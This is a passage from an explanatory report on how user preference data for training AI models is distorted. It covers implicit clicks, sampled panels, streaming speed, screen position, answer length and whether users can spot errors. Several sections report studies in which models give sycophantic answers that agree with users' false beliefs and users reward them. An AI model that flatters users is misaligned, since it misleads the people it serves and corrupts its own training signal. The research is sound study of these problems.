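Implicit feedback makes the problem harder, because users who don't click a button can either dislike the answer or have no interest in the button. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of copying in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. People often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy one from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. The paper's method estimates how likely the user is to have liked each answer and how likely they would be to copy it if they liked it. It uses both estimates to judge which uncopied answers users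 probably liked.

The method was tested on three public datasets with known ratings by hiding some of the positive labels, at rates that depended on the true rating. On one dataset, the new method explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12% for a model that treated every missing signal as dislike and 6% for a standard inverse-propensity method. On the other two datasets, the inverse-propensity method helped slightly, and the new method again did best.

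The proof that the new method is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, but logs alone are not enough to confirm this. If users copy 10% of some type of answer, they may like 20% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or they may like half and copy 20% of the ones they like. The logs would be the same in both cases.

### Invitations, panels and population weights

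Inviting users at random fixes only the second stage of drop-out. In the worked example, every user saw the comparison, and the vote still came out wrong. Random invitation works better when the developer also persuades more invited users to respond, for example by paying them. If casual users answered 10% of the time instead of 1%, the short answer would get 53% of the votes without any weighting. Forcing everyone to choose would also raise the response rate, but some people would click at random.

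A paid panel lets the developer decide whom to ask. Petrova and colleagues recruited participants in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and required at least three turns of conversation before the comparison. They then estimated each group's preferences and combined them in proportion to census figures. But panel members have volunteered for paid online studies, so census weights can't correct for differences between volunteers and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers criticise arenas for relying on self-selected visitors, but they work for Prolific, the company that supplied their panel.

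Weighting votes to match a population requires information about the voters. compar:IA cannot do this because it lets people vote without an account and does not ask their age, occupation or education. Termignon and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the site easy to use. A developer also has to choose which population to match, since a country's adults and an assistant's users are different groups.

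PRISM is unusual among preference datasets because it records who the raters were. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRISM recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries through Prolific. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Another 33 country-specific studies balanced gender where possible. The dataset is still disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

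### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to test whether a more representative set of raters produces a different assistant. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use sortition to choose members by lottery while meeting quotas. The researchers set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then chose the lottery that met these quotas and gave the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection, then the next least likely, and so on.

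They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" trained only on the preferences of 145 raters drawn in one lottery, the largest panel that could meet the quotas. The "soft panel" kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection:

loss = Σ πᵢLᵢ / Σ πᵢ

Here πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the average DPO loss on that rater's pairs. Averaging within each rater stops raters who supplied many comparisons from counting more. The soft loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all possible draws.

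The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each dataset for the same number of steps. They compared the models on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each question five times. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Win rate against the full pool |
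| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 52.0% |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 61.8% |

A fourth model, trained on ratings from 230 people whom PRISM marks as representative of the United States, ranked between the models trained on the two panels. The order was the same at all three sizes.

The hard panel's large lead probably does not come from representation alone, because both panels are meant to represent the same population and their losses are equal on average. Its training also repeated each pair about ten times as often. To check whether this explained the lead, the researchers trained the models with less data for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others', and the order stayed the same.

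The soft panel offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same pairs as the full pool for the same number of passes. Its advantage was only two percentage points, and some of that could come from giving each rater equal weight before applying the lottery weights. The quotas made the panel resemble Americans on seven characteristics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. No people judged the final answers.

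Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that pooling preferences from varied raters can serve individuals well. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare models without knowing which was which. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences did almost as well as one adapted to each participant. But only 35% of the raters came back for another paid study, and the pooled model was trained on preferences from the group they belonged to, so the result is little evidence about people PRISM never reached.

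### What users know that labellers don't

Replacing users with a representative panel also has a drawback, because hired labellers can misjudge what the person asking wanted, as InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged. Inverse-propensity weighting would reduce the influence of heavy users, who may have learned to notice faults that casual users would miss.

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared people's ratings of their own conversations with four chatbots to ratings by other workers who read the transcripts. Across 1,920 conversations, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 for individual conversations, but 0.97 for each chatbot's average. Outsiders may therefore be adequate for choosing a model but poor at labelling single conversations for training. The original participants were also paid workers, acting out assigned situations, so the study shows the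 value of having had the conversation but doesn't test whether people judge better when they need the answer.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders' combined ratings were moderately reliable for usefulness and satisfaction, but much less reliable for rapport and how human the system seemed.

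*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) makes the strongest case for users. The researchers took answers that users had criticised in real conversations and asked models to improve them, with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. The researchers then selected cases in which only the version written with the comment had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge that did not see the comment often overlooked the faults users had noticed, preferring the fixed version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

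Another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, but its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers also tested answers with errors they had inserted themselves. The judge agreed well with people on those answers, and comments again helped both models.

These comments contain far more information than a click, but the researchers did not use all of them. A filtering model classified only 48% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. In one excluded case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The correction was useful for answering that user, and no labeller could have supplied it.

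## How the display of two answers changes the choice

Users who know what they need and read both answers may still choose one because it appeared faster, stood on the right or had neater headings. A presentation effect is a change in the choice caused by how a product displays the answers rather than by their content. The score has no term for the display, so training treats any such effect as if the text had caused it.

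### When one answer appears at once

compar:IA's reuse of stored answers shows how much delivery can matter. The site normally streams each answer, so the words appear as the model writes them. From 16 March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, a random draw decided whether the visitor got a new, streamed answer or a stored one.

The site's developers wanted stored answers to look streamed, so their code sent the text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. However, a flaw in the server ended a pause early whenever text arrived for the other answer. Half of the stored answers finished within 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer to the same prompts took 4.3 seconds, so one side of the screen filled almost instantly while the other was usually still appearing.

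Chen and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, in which chance assigns people to different conditions without a researcher arranging it. They identified 11,699 answers that the draw could have affected. Visitors picked a winner in 1,005 votes on conversations with at least one such answer. When a stored answer faced a new one, the stored answer won 22% of the time. After the researchers adjusted for the prompt, the pair of models and the week, showing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4.

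Stored answers repeat earlier ones word for word, so the researchers could also compare votes on the same text in both forms. On average, the 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won 57% of them when streamed and 29% when shown at once. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score drops by about 1.2, more than the gap between two answers that people prefer 73% to 27%. A reward model trained on these votes would score a text lower the more often the site had replayed it.

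Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and they described stored answers as worse in substance. The table shows the difference in how often they used each label, in percentage points.

| Label | Stored answers compared with new ones | The same text, stored compared with streamed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

Appearing quickly does not make a text less complete. The labels were optional and visitors chose them when they voted, so the labels may be justifications for a choice already made, like the explanations Wu's participants gave for answers they had rejected. A developer who asked these voters for their reasons would have blamed the text rather than how quickly it appeared.

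A tie button did not prevent the problem either. When a stored answer appeared beside a new one, the share of ties among votes fell by 9.8 points from a base of 36.1%, apparently because the display gave some voters a preference they would not otherwise have had. If a tie counts as half a win, a stored answer lost 15.9 points.

Stored answers received fewer thumbs-ups partly because of the contrast with an answer still appearing beside them. When both answers were new, 5.6% of answers received a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a stored answer beside a new one, but only 1.4 points lower when both answers were stored and neither was still appearing.

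### How far the result extends

The penalty persisted in the obvious checks. It was 24.7 points excluding prompts whose answers depend on the date, 24.3 excluding the prompt with the most votes, and 25.7 controlling for the length of both answers. When both answers were subject to the draw, it was 30.3 points. The comparison of identical texts is not fully random, because every text had to appear as a new answer first. But the difference was still about 28 points among the 44 texts that were subject to the draw every time they appeared.

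The prompts are the main limitation. The site could reuse an answer only if someone had already typed the same words, so many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, or exercises students had copied out. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers the draw could have affected. The penalty might be smaller for someone with a personal question about lisinopril, who has a reason to read closely. It might also be larger, since the estimated penalty rises from 19 points for short answers to 48 for long ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that trend.

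The experiment also doesn't show why voters disliked stored answers. People may value an answer more when they can see work going into it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which users of simulated travel sites valued the service more after watching it search than after getting the same results immediately. Alternatively, text that appears gradually may be easier to follow than text that appears all at once. The researchers suggest showing everyone the same answers at the same pace and telling half of them that software sets the pace regardless of the work done. If the effect is weaker in that half, perceived effort explains at least part of it.

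### Slow answers

This does not mean that slower answers win. The same study looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed, taking a median of 20 seconds each. Difficult questions and long answers take more time, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would confuse the effect of speed with the effect of content. The study therefore measured how long each answer took relative to the usual time for that model and amount of text. It also used days when a model's provider was busy, which slowed all of that model's answers for reasons unrelated to the visitor.

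When congestion doubled the time an answer took, its chance of winning fell by an estimated 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.4 to a gain of 1.4. The estimated loss was somewhat larger when the analysis ignored which model was on the left, and neither version showed a clear gain. In a laboratory study cited in the paper, people who waited 9 seconds for the first word found the answers more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds, but that delay came before any text appeared.

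Slow answers had a clearer effect on what visitors did next. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, users were also less likely to continue after a slow reply. If a label is based on whether the conversation continues, the delay is counted against the text of the answer, as Chai's experiment with added delays suggested. Side-by-side choices avoid this problem when the delay affects both answers equally.

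### Left and right

The evidence on position is weaker, and the effects are smaller. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, paid labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Excluding the remaining tasks, which had no overall preference, the second answer won 53.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations. The labellers may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Labellers also gave each answer its own helpfulness rating, and the second answer got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This fits the idea that the second answers were better, but the labellers could see both answers while rating them, so the order could have influenced the ratings too.

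In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four models in four panels and then rank them. They shuffled the panels, so stronger models can't explain an advantage for one position. Participants ranked the rightmost model first 28.6% of the time and each of the other three between 23.2% and 24.1%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Only the rightmost panel's advantage was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people who read from left to right may pay uneven attention to a screen. The study used four panels, so it doesn't show what happens with two.

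compar:IA does show two answers, and it assigns the sides at random. In the natural experiment, the left answer won 50% of decisive votes when both answers were new and 49% when both were stored. These figures come from a sample of only 363 votes, which also includes the votes between a stored and a new answer. Each therefore has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and a lean as small as the one among the paid labellers could easily go unnoticed.

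Some of the difference may arise because compar:IA's visitors could call a tie and Wang and colleagues' labellers could not. Someone who sees no difference between the answers but has to pick one may choose by position. Consistent with this, 3.7 of the 5.1 points came from tasks whose overall verdict was that one answer was only slightly better.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, report that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time across three preference datasets. This figure can't show whether position affected the choices, because the researchers shuffled the pairs after people had chosen, which would produce an even split however strongly people favoured one side.

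An answer's position can affect AI judges much more than it affects people. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants and hold the conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge to avoid careless clicks could introduce a stronger position bias than users have.

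### What random order achieves

We can add position to the Bradley–Terry model as an extra term:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + δp)

Here p is 1 if A is in the favoured position and −1 if B is, and δ is the strength of the effect. If two answers are equally good and the second wins 53.3% of the time, δ is about 0.13.

If A's true score is 1 higher than B's, A wins 75.6% of the time in the favoured position and 70.4% in the other. If the product places the answers at random, A wins 73.0% overall, almost exactly the 73.1% it would win without a position effect. Random order stops the favoured position from helping the same kind of answer every time, although individual users are still biased towards that position.

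Showing the answers in a fixed order is much riskier. If a developer always showed the current model's answer on the left and the candidate replacement's on the right, and users favored the right side by this amount, an equally good candidate would win 53.3% of the choices. Over 10,000 choices, that margin would look like firm evidence of an improvement.

### What users read before they choose

Position may also affect which words a user reads. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded where 59 paid workers looked and moved their mouse as they questioned language models about topics from Wikipedia. The workers compared two answers side by side in 695 tasks and saw one answer at a time in another 641. The researchers used the workers' own webcams to estimate their gaze about ten times a second.

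On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and they spent more of their time near the beginning when answers were longer. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but around the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand answer, which they also read faster.

Individual readers differed greatly from this average. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back to reread, and some barely read the answer. If the warning about lisinopril came in the last paragraph of a long answer, a user could easily choose without seeing it.

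The workers also tended to prefer the answer they had read further into, but they may have read further because they already liked it. Models given only the text predicted their choices correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%.

These results come from a small and unusual group. Before the researchers removed 24 workers for poor-quality data, 27 people had completed 80% of the tasks. Webcams give only a rough estimate of gaze, so the finding about particular words is less certain than the finding that people tend to look near the top. Ordinary users may well read less than these workers did. The workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which users of a product don't have to do, and the researchers screened out some of the people who had looked at too little of the text.

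### Subtracting the effect of length and formatting

Users can see an answer's length and layout before they read it. In PRISM-X, where opening answers averaged around 300 characters, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose an answer by 1.57. On compar:IA, an answer about 2.7 times as long as the other won 13.9 percentage points more often, with the two models held fixed.

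Arenas try to remove this influence from their rankings. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a method called style control. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

- r_A and r_B are the ratings of the two models.
- z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold passages and list items.
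- γ₁ to γ₄ measure how strongly each difference influences votes.

A regression estimates the ratings r and the γ values together from the votes. Arena writes that the length difference gets its own score, "just like each model". It then ranks models by r alone, as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If A usually writes longer answers and the regression attributes 0.25 of that 0.41 to length, a gap of 0.16 remains. The adjusted ratings then predict that A would win 54% of votes between answers of equal length. The regression can separate the two contributions only if the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, votes between these two models could not show whether people liked A or liked length, and the estimate of length's effect would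 have to come from other pairs of models.

Style control began as an alternative ranking. It has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a separate project that rates models from people's votes. *RSI Arena* applies the same kind of control, counting the four features over every turn of a conversation. Like Arena, it excludes conversations that use web search, because answers with search results and citations differ in style from ordinary ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, states that the ranking code is open source and that the site has logged every change of method since July 2025, so outsiders can check the calculation.

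The strength of the length effect varies. Arena's published coefficient from 2024 is 0.249, which means that an answer one unit longer on the regression's rescaled measure beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. *RSI Arena* estimated 0.394 in one stage of its voting, which gives 60%, and 0.169 in another, with an interval that includes zero. A developer should therefore estimate the effect from its own users' choices rather than borrow an arena's figure.

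The same approach can account for other parts of the display. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general form and lists presentation order and time pressure among the factors it could include. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking published in September 2025 that controls for loading time, length and formatting. compar:IA could likewise have controlled for whether an answer was stored.

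### When layout is part of the answer

Subtracting the effect of loading time makes sense if the aim is to judge the text. Length and formatting are harder to correct for, because they are part of the text and may make it better. Numbered steps are easier to follow while installing software, and a table can be the best way to compare three phones. In the ibuprofen example, the better answer is longer because it includes the warning about blood pressure and the kidneys. A method that treats every extra word as bias would give the answer less credit for that warning.

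*What Wins a Vote?* points out that Chatbot Arena's adjustment changed the ranking but could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. The regression shows that votes correlate with length when the models are held fixed, but not whether people chose longer answers for their length or for the information in the additional words. The features also tend to occur together, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a list, for example, from the effect of the length it adds.

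One way to judge the adjustment, used in the same paper, is to compare the adjusted ranking with independent measures of what models can do. If the adjustment brings the ranking closer to those measures, it has probably removed something unrelated to capability. This comparison doesn't measure the value of a clear layout, since equally capable models can differ in how well they explain things.

Controlling for answer length can change a conclusion. PRISM-X included models whose instructions contained a description of the participant. Participants ranked these models below the generic model, but the models' opening answers were also shorter, averaging 262 characters compared with 306. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the difference in rankings was no longer statistically significant. Participants may have disliked the brevity more than the attempt at personalisation.

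The method is harder to apply to a reward model than to a leaderboard. A leaderboard gives each model a single rating, so the length of a particular answer can enter only through γ. A reward model takes the whole text as input and can learn to score length directly. If a developer adds a length term during training and removes it afterwards, the reward model may still have learned part of the length effect, so training needs a further constraint that keeps length out of r. Position and loading time don't cause this difficulty as long as they are unrelated to the text, so a developer can include them in training and drop them when scoring new answers.

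### Why shuffling can't repair a regeneration

A product can place two simultaneous answers in random order. It can't do this with a regeneration, because the user has always seen the old answer first. If we write the order effect as δ again, then:

P(new beats old) = σ(r_new − r_old + δ)

In a side-by-side choice, the order effect δ favours each model's answers about half the time, so a regression can separate it from quality. In regenerations, δ always has the same sign. Suppose that, after regenerating, users call the new answer better in 70% of the cases in which they name a winner, which corresponds to a total of 0.85 in the formula. The new answers might be better by 0.85 with no order effect, or by 0.35 with an order effect of 0.5, and collecting more clicks would not show which.

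The developer can't attribute the entire 0.85 to order. The same model wrote both answers, but many users regenerate because the old answer was bad, so the old answers are worse on average. Swapping the columns in the stored data doesn't help, because it changes only the order in the file, not the order in which the user read the answers.

Regeneration differs from a side-by-side choice in more than the order of the answers. The user read the old answer before deciding to ask for another, and read the new one with the old one in mind. If the old answer is no longer on the screen, the user has to compare the new one with it from memory. If the server supplies a stored answer to a repeated prompt, the delivery may differ too.

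An order effect in favour of new answers would lower scores most for the kinds of answer that people regenerate most often. For example, if users regenerate refusals more often than other answers to the same prompts, refusals will more often be the old answer, and the order effect will make their scores lower than users' opinions of them justify. A developer could avoid this by showing both answers in random order to someone who has seen neither, but that person might misjudge what the original user wanted.

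### Equal delivery and comparisons of what users saw

Random assignment works well for small effects like position, but only partly corrects for large ones. Suppose answer A is better by 1 in log-odds, and appearing immediately lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 1.2, as the identical texts on compar:IA suggest. If one answer, chosen at random, appears immediately, A wins about 90% of the time when that is the other answer and 45% when it is A. The average is 67.5%, so the inferred gap is 0.73 instead of 1. Random assignment gives neither answer an unfair advantage, but the developer learns less from the choices.

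It is better to deliver both answers in the same way. Chen and colleagues recommend that arenas either do this or record how fast each answer streams, whether it was stored and whether its reasoning is shown, and then adjust for these factors. A product could hold back the faster answer until the slower one was ready, then stream both at a readable pace. This would make users wait longer, and the same study suggests that long waits discourage further questions. A developer might therefore accept the delay only for the small share of prompts on which it asks users to choose.

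Delivering both answers in the same way doesn't ensure that the user reads both. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Qwen App, Alibaba's AI assistant. After the app edits an image, it suggests three further edits, and users may not look at every one.

The researchers counted a clicked suggestion as better than only the unclicked ones above it, a rule that Radlinski and Joachims had tested on search results. A click on the third suggestion could produce two preference pairs, a click on the second could produce one, and a click on the first produced none. They obtained 173,071 pairs from 232,281 usable records. They discarded about 44% of the records because these had no usable suggestion above the clicked one.

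With equal numbers of pairs, a reward model trained this way correctly predicted 69.0% of held-out clicks, compared with 61.9% for one trained without the rule. Agreement with experts improved less. When experts saw a clear difference in quality, small reward models agreed with them 49.0% of the time without the rule and 51.5% with it, although the model trained with the rule also had more training pairs. A larger model trained with the rule reached 56.9%.

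Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule reduces position bias without removing it. In every pair it produces, the winner was lower on the screen than the loser. This is harmless if the order is random, but if the app always put one type of edit near the bottom, that type could only win or be left out. The rule also discards data from every user who was happy with the first suggestion.

When two answers appear side by side, neither is above the other, so a product would need other evidence that the user saw both. As with regenerations, scrolling could provide that evidence for long answers but not for short ones. Counting only choices backed by such evidence would also exclude people in a hurry and people who stopped reading an answer because they could already tell it was bad.

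## Whether users pick the correct answer

Users may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, even when they read both in full and the answers arrive at the same speed and in the same layout. Whether they can tell depends largely on what they asked for.

### What a user can check before clicking

| Request | Clear from the screen | Clear only later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril? | Whether the answer mentions lisinopril, and how reassuring it is | Whether the advice was safe |
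| Write a function that sorts dates | Programming language, length, comments | Whether the code runs and copes with unusual dates |
| Which of these televisions should I buy? | Whether the answer recommends one, and why | Whether the television has the promised features |
| Make this email more polite | Tone, length, whether the meaning survived | How the recipient reacts |

People agree more about faults they can see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had paid workers check AI-written texts for ten kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a text refused a reasonable request, but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

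People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so checking an answer means looking it up. Arena used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from its visitors' comparisons. Answers written without web search contained five checkable claims on average, so a careful voter comparing two answers would have about ten to check. At two minutes each, that would take 20 minutes. Some claims take much longer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) allowed up to 30 minutes per claim when checking facts in AI conversations.

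About 87% of the claims in those Arena answers were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would be entirely correct only half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). In a quarter of such pairs, both answers would contain an error, and the voter would have to judge which answer's errors were worse.

The answer also shapes what the user expects to happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the value a user predicts right after a conversation from the value they get after acting on it. In its model of shopping advice, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying something unsuitable is worth −1. A suitable purchase is worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best purchase is worth 1.

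Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. One answer correctly states this, so the shopper expects to buy nothing and get a value of 0. The other falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K, so the shopper expects a value of 1 from buying it. The false answer therefore looks better by 1 when the shopper chooses, but the television's actual value to the shopper is -1. Seeing the two answers together helps a little, because the contradiction shows that one of them must be wrong, though not which one.

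### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether wording affects the errors people find. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

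| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors in these texts less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, compared with a little over half as often in cautious texts. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style and knew what they were testing.

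The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of texts, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Users in the middle of a task are not told or paid to check facts.

In a separate part of the study, one group marked errors while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the ratings most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did. Assertive texts tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this can't show whether confidence made a text seem better or good texts seemed more confident.

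Workers' general impressions of an answer also affected their search for errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer written for a different prompt. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be true. So asking users which answer is more accurate may partly measure which one they like better.

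### Answers that agree with the user

A user who holds a mistaken belief may also choose the wrong answer because it agrees with them. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, they prepared one answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer convincing, they used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts.

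Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The workers were not the people who held the belief, so a user choosing between answers about their own belief might do worse. But users can look things up, and few real answers will be as polished as the best of 4,096.

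The same researchers studied 15,000 of the pairs that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

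Agreement is often the right response, however, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge the user's claims in three preference datasets, and then whether each answer agreed when it should have corrected the user, or pushed back when the user was right. From the reported rates, we can work out how often such an answer won against one that did not make the same mistake.

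| Dataset | Who chose | Wins when only this answer wrongly agreed | Wins when only this answer wrongly pushed back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 50% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and mostly appears where agreement is appropriate. This is good evidence that users don't simply reward flattery. But if people reliably noticed wrongful agreement, they would choose it far less than half the time, and none of the three groups did. Arena's visitors rejected answers that wrongly contradicted them about three times out of four, but slightly favoured answers that wrongly agreed with them. This is probably because users who are right can recognise a bad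 correction, while users who are wrong don't realise that an answer agreeing with them is also wrong.

Random grading errors would pull all these figures towards 50%, and AI graders agreed only moderately about which answers were at fault. The results also varied with the kind of claim. When Arena's visitors made a false claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. But when visitors who made a false claim seemed open to disagreement, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

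People also like agreeable assistants in experiments with whole conversations. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up correct 82% of the time. The version without special instructions was correct 60% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated their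 satisfaction with the accurate version 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the version without special instructions, and found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy.

The researchers call this an accuracy–approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Whether to adopt a four-day week has no factually correct answer, so these participants did not choose falsehood over truth. They may have disliked the assistant's tone when it disagreed. The openly sycophantic versions also scored no better on approval than the version without special instructions.

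Ratings from a real product suggest the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* found that conversations with Claude with signs of potentially disempowering the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a better answer.

### What experts find when they re-check votes

A more direct test is to have experts look at the same pairs and judge the votes.

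*SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. Three of the site's creators re-checked a random sample of votes. Of the 133 votes in the results, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% acceptable but open to argument, and 9% incorrect. The creators had an interest in the votes being good, and they could see how people had voted, which makes it easier to find a vote reasonable. The voters also had an unusual advantage, because they were researchers judging answers about research.

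For *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that can search the web, three experts re-judged 100 votes by ordinary visitors. Excluding ties, they agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, while random voting would give 50%. If the experts were always right, about a third of the visitors' choices would be wrong. *Search Arena* does not draw that conclusion, because it treats a vote as the user's personal preference rather than a judgment of correctness.

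Surge AI reports a much worse result. It reviewed 500 votes from Chatbot Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented details about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells expert labelling, so it benefits if people distrust public votes. Its figure is also hard to interpret. If every vote and review had named a winner, 52% disagreement would mean voters did no better than chance, which doesn't fit the *Search Arena* result. Disagreements over ties may explain part of the difference.

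Arena's own fact-check is far larger, covering about 170,000 comparisons. Arena compared each model's score from people's votes with a score for the accuracy of the model's claims. The two scores had a weak positive correlation, and Arena describes them as "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Most of the models that people liked best fell in the ranking as Arena gave more weight to factual accuracy.

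This result concerns models, not individual votes, and the fact-checking score can also be high for unhelpful answers. A model that refuses to give any information makes no false claims, but users have good reason to vote against it. A true answer to a question nobody asked would also score well. Arena therefore combines the two measures and gives facts a default weight of 25% in its new ranking.

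A small calculation shows how votes can contain some information about accuracy and still be poor labels for individual pairs. Suppose model A answers correctly 80% of the time and model B 60%, independently of each other. A is the only one to be right in 32% of pairs, and B in 12%. In those pairs, suppose users choose the correct answer 60% of the time, and in all other pairs they split evenly. A then wins:

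0.32 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 52%

With 10,000 votes, a developer could detect that A is better. But when one answer was right and the other wrong, 40% of the records would still have the wrong answer as the winner. And if users liked B's style enough to give it three more points overall, B would win despite being less accurate.

### Knowledge, time and sources

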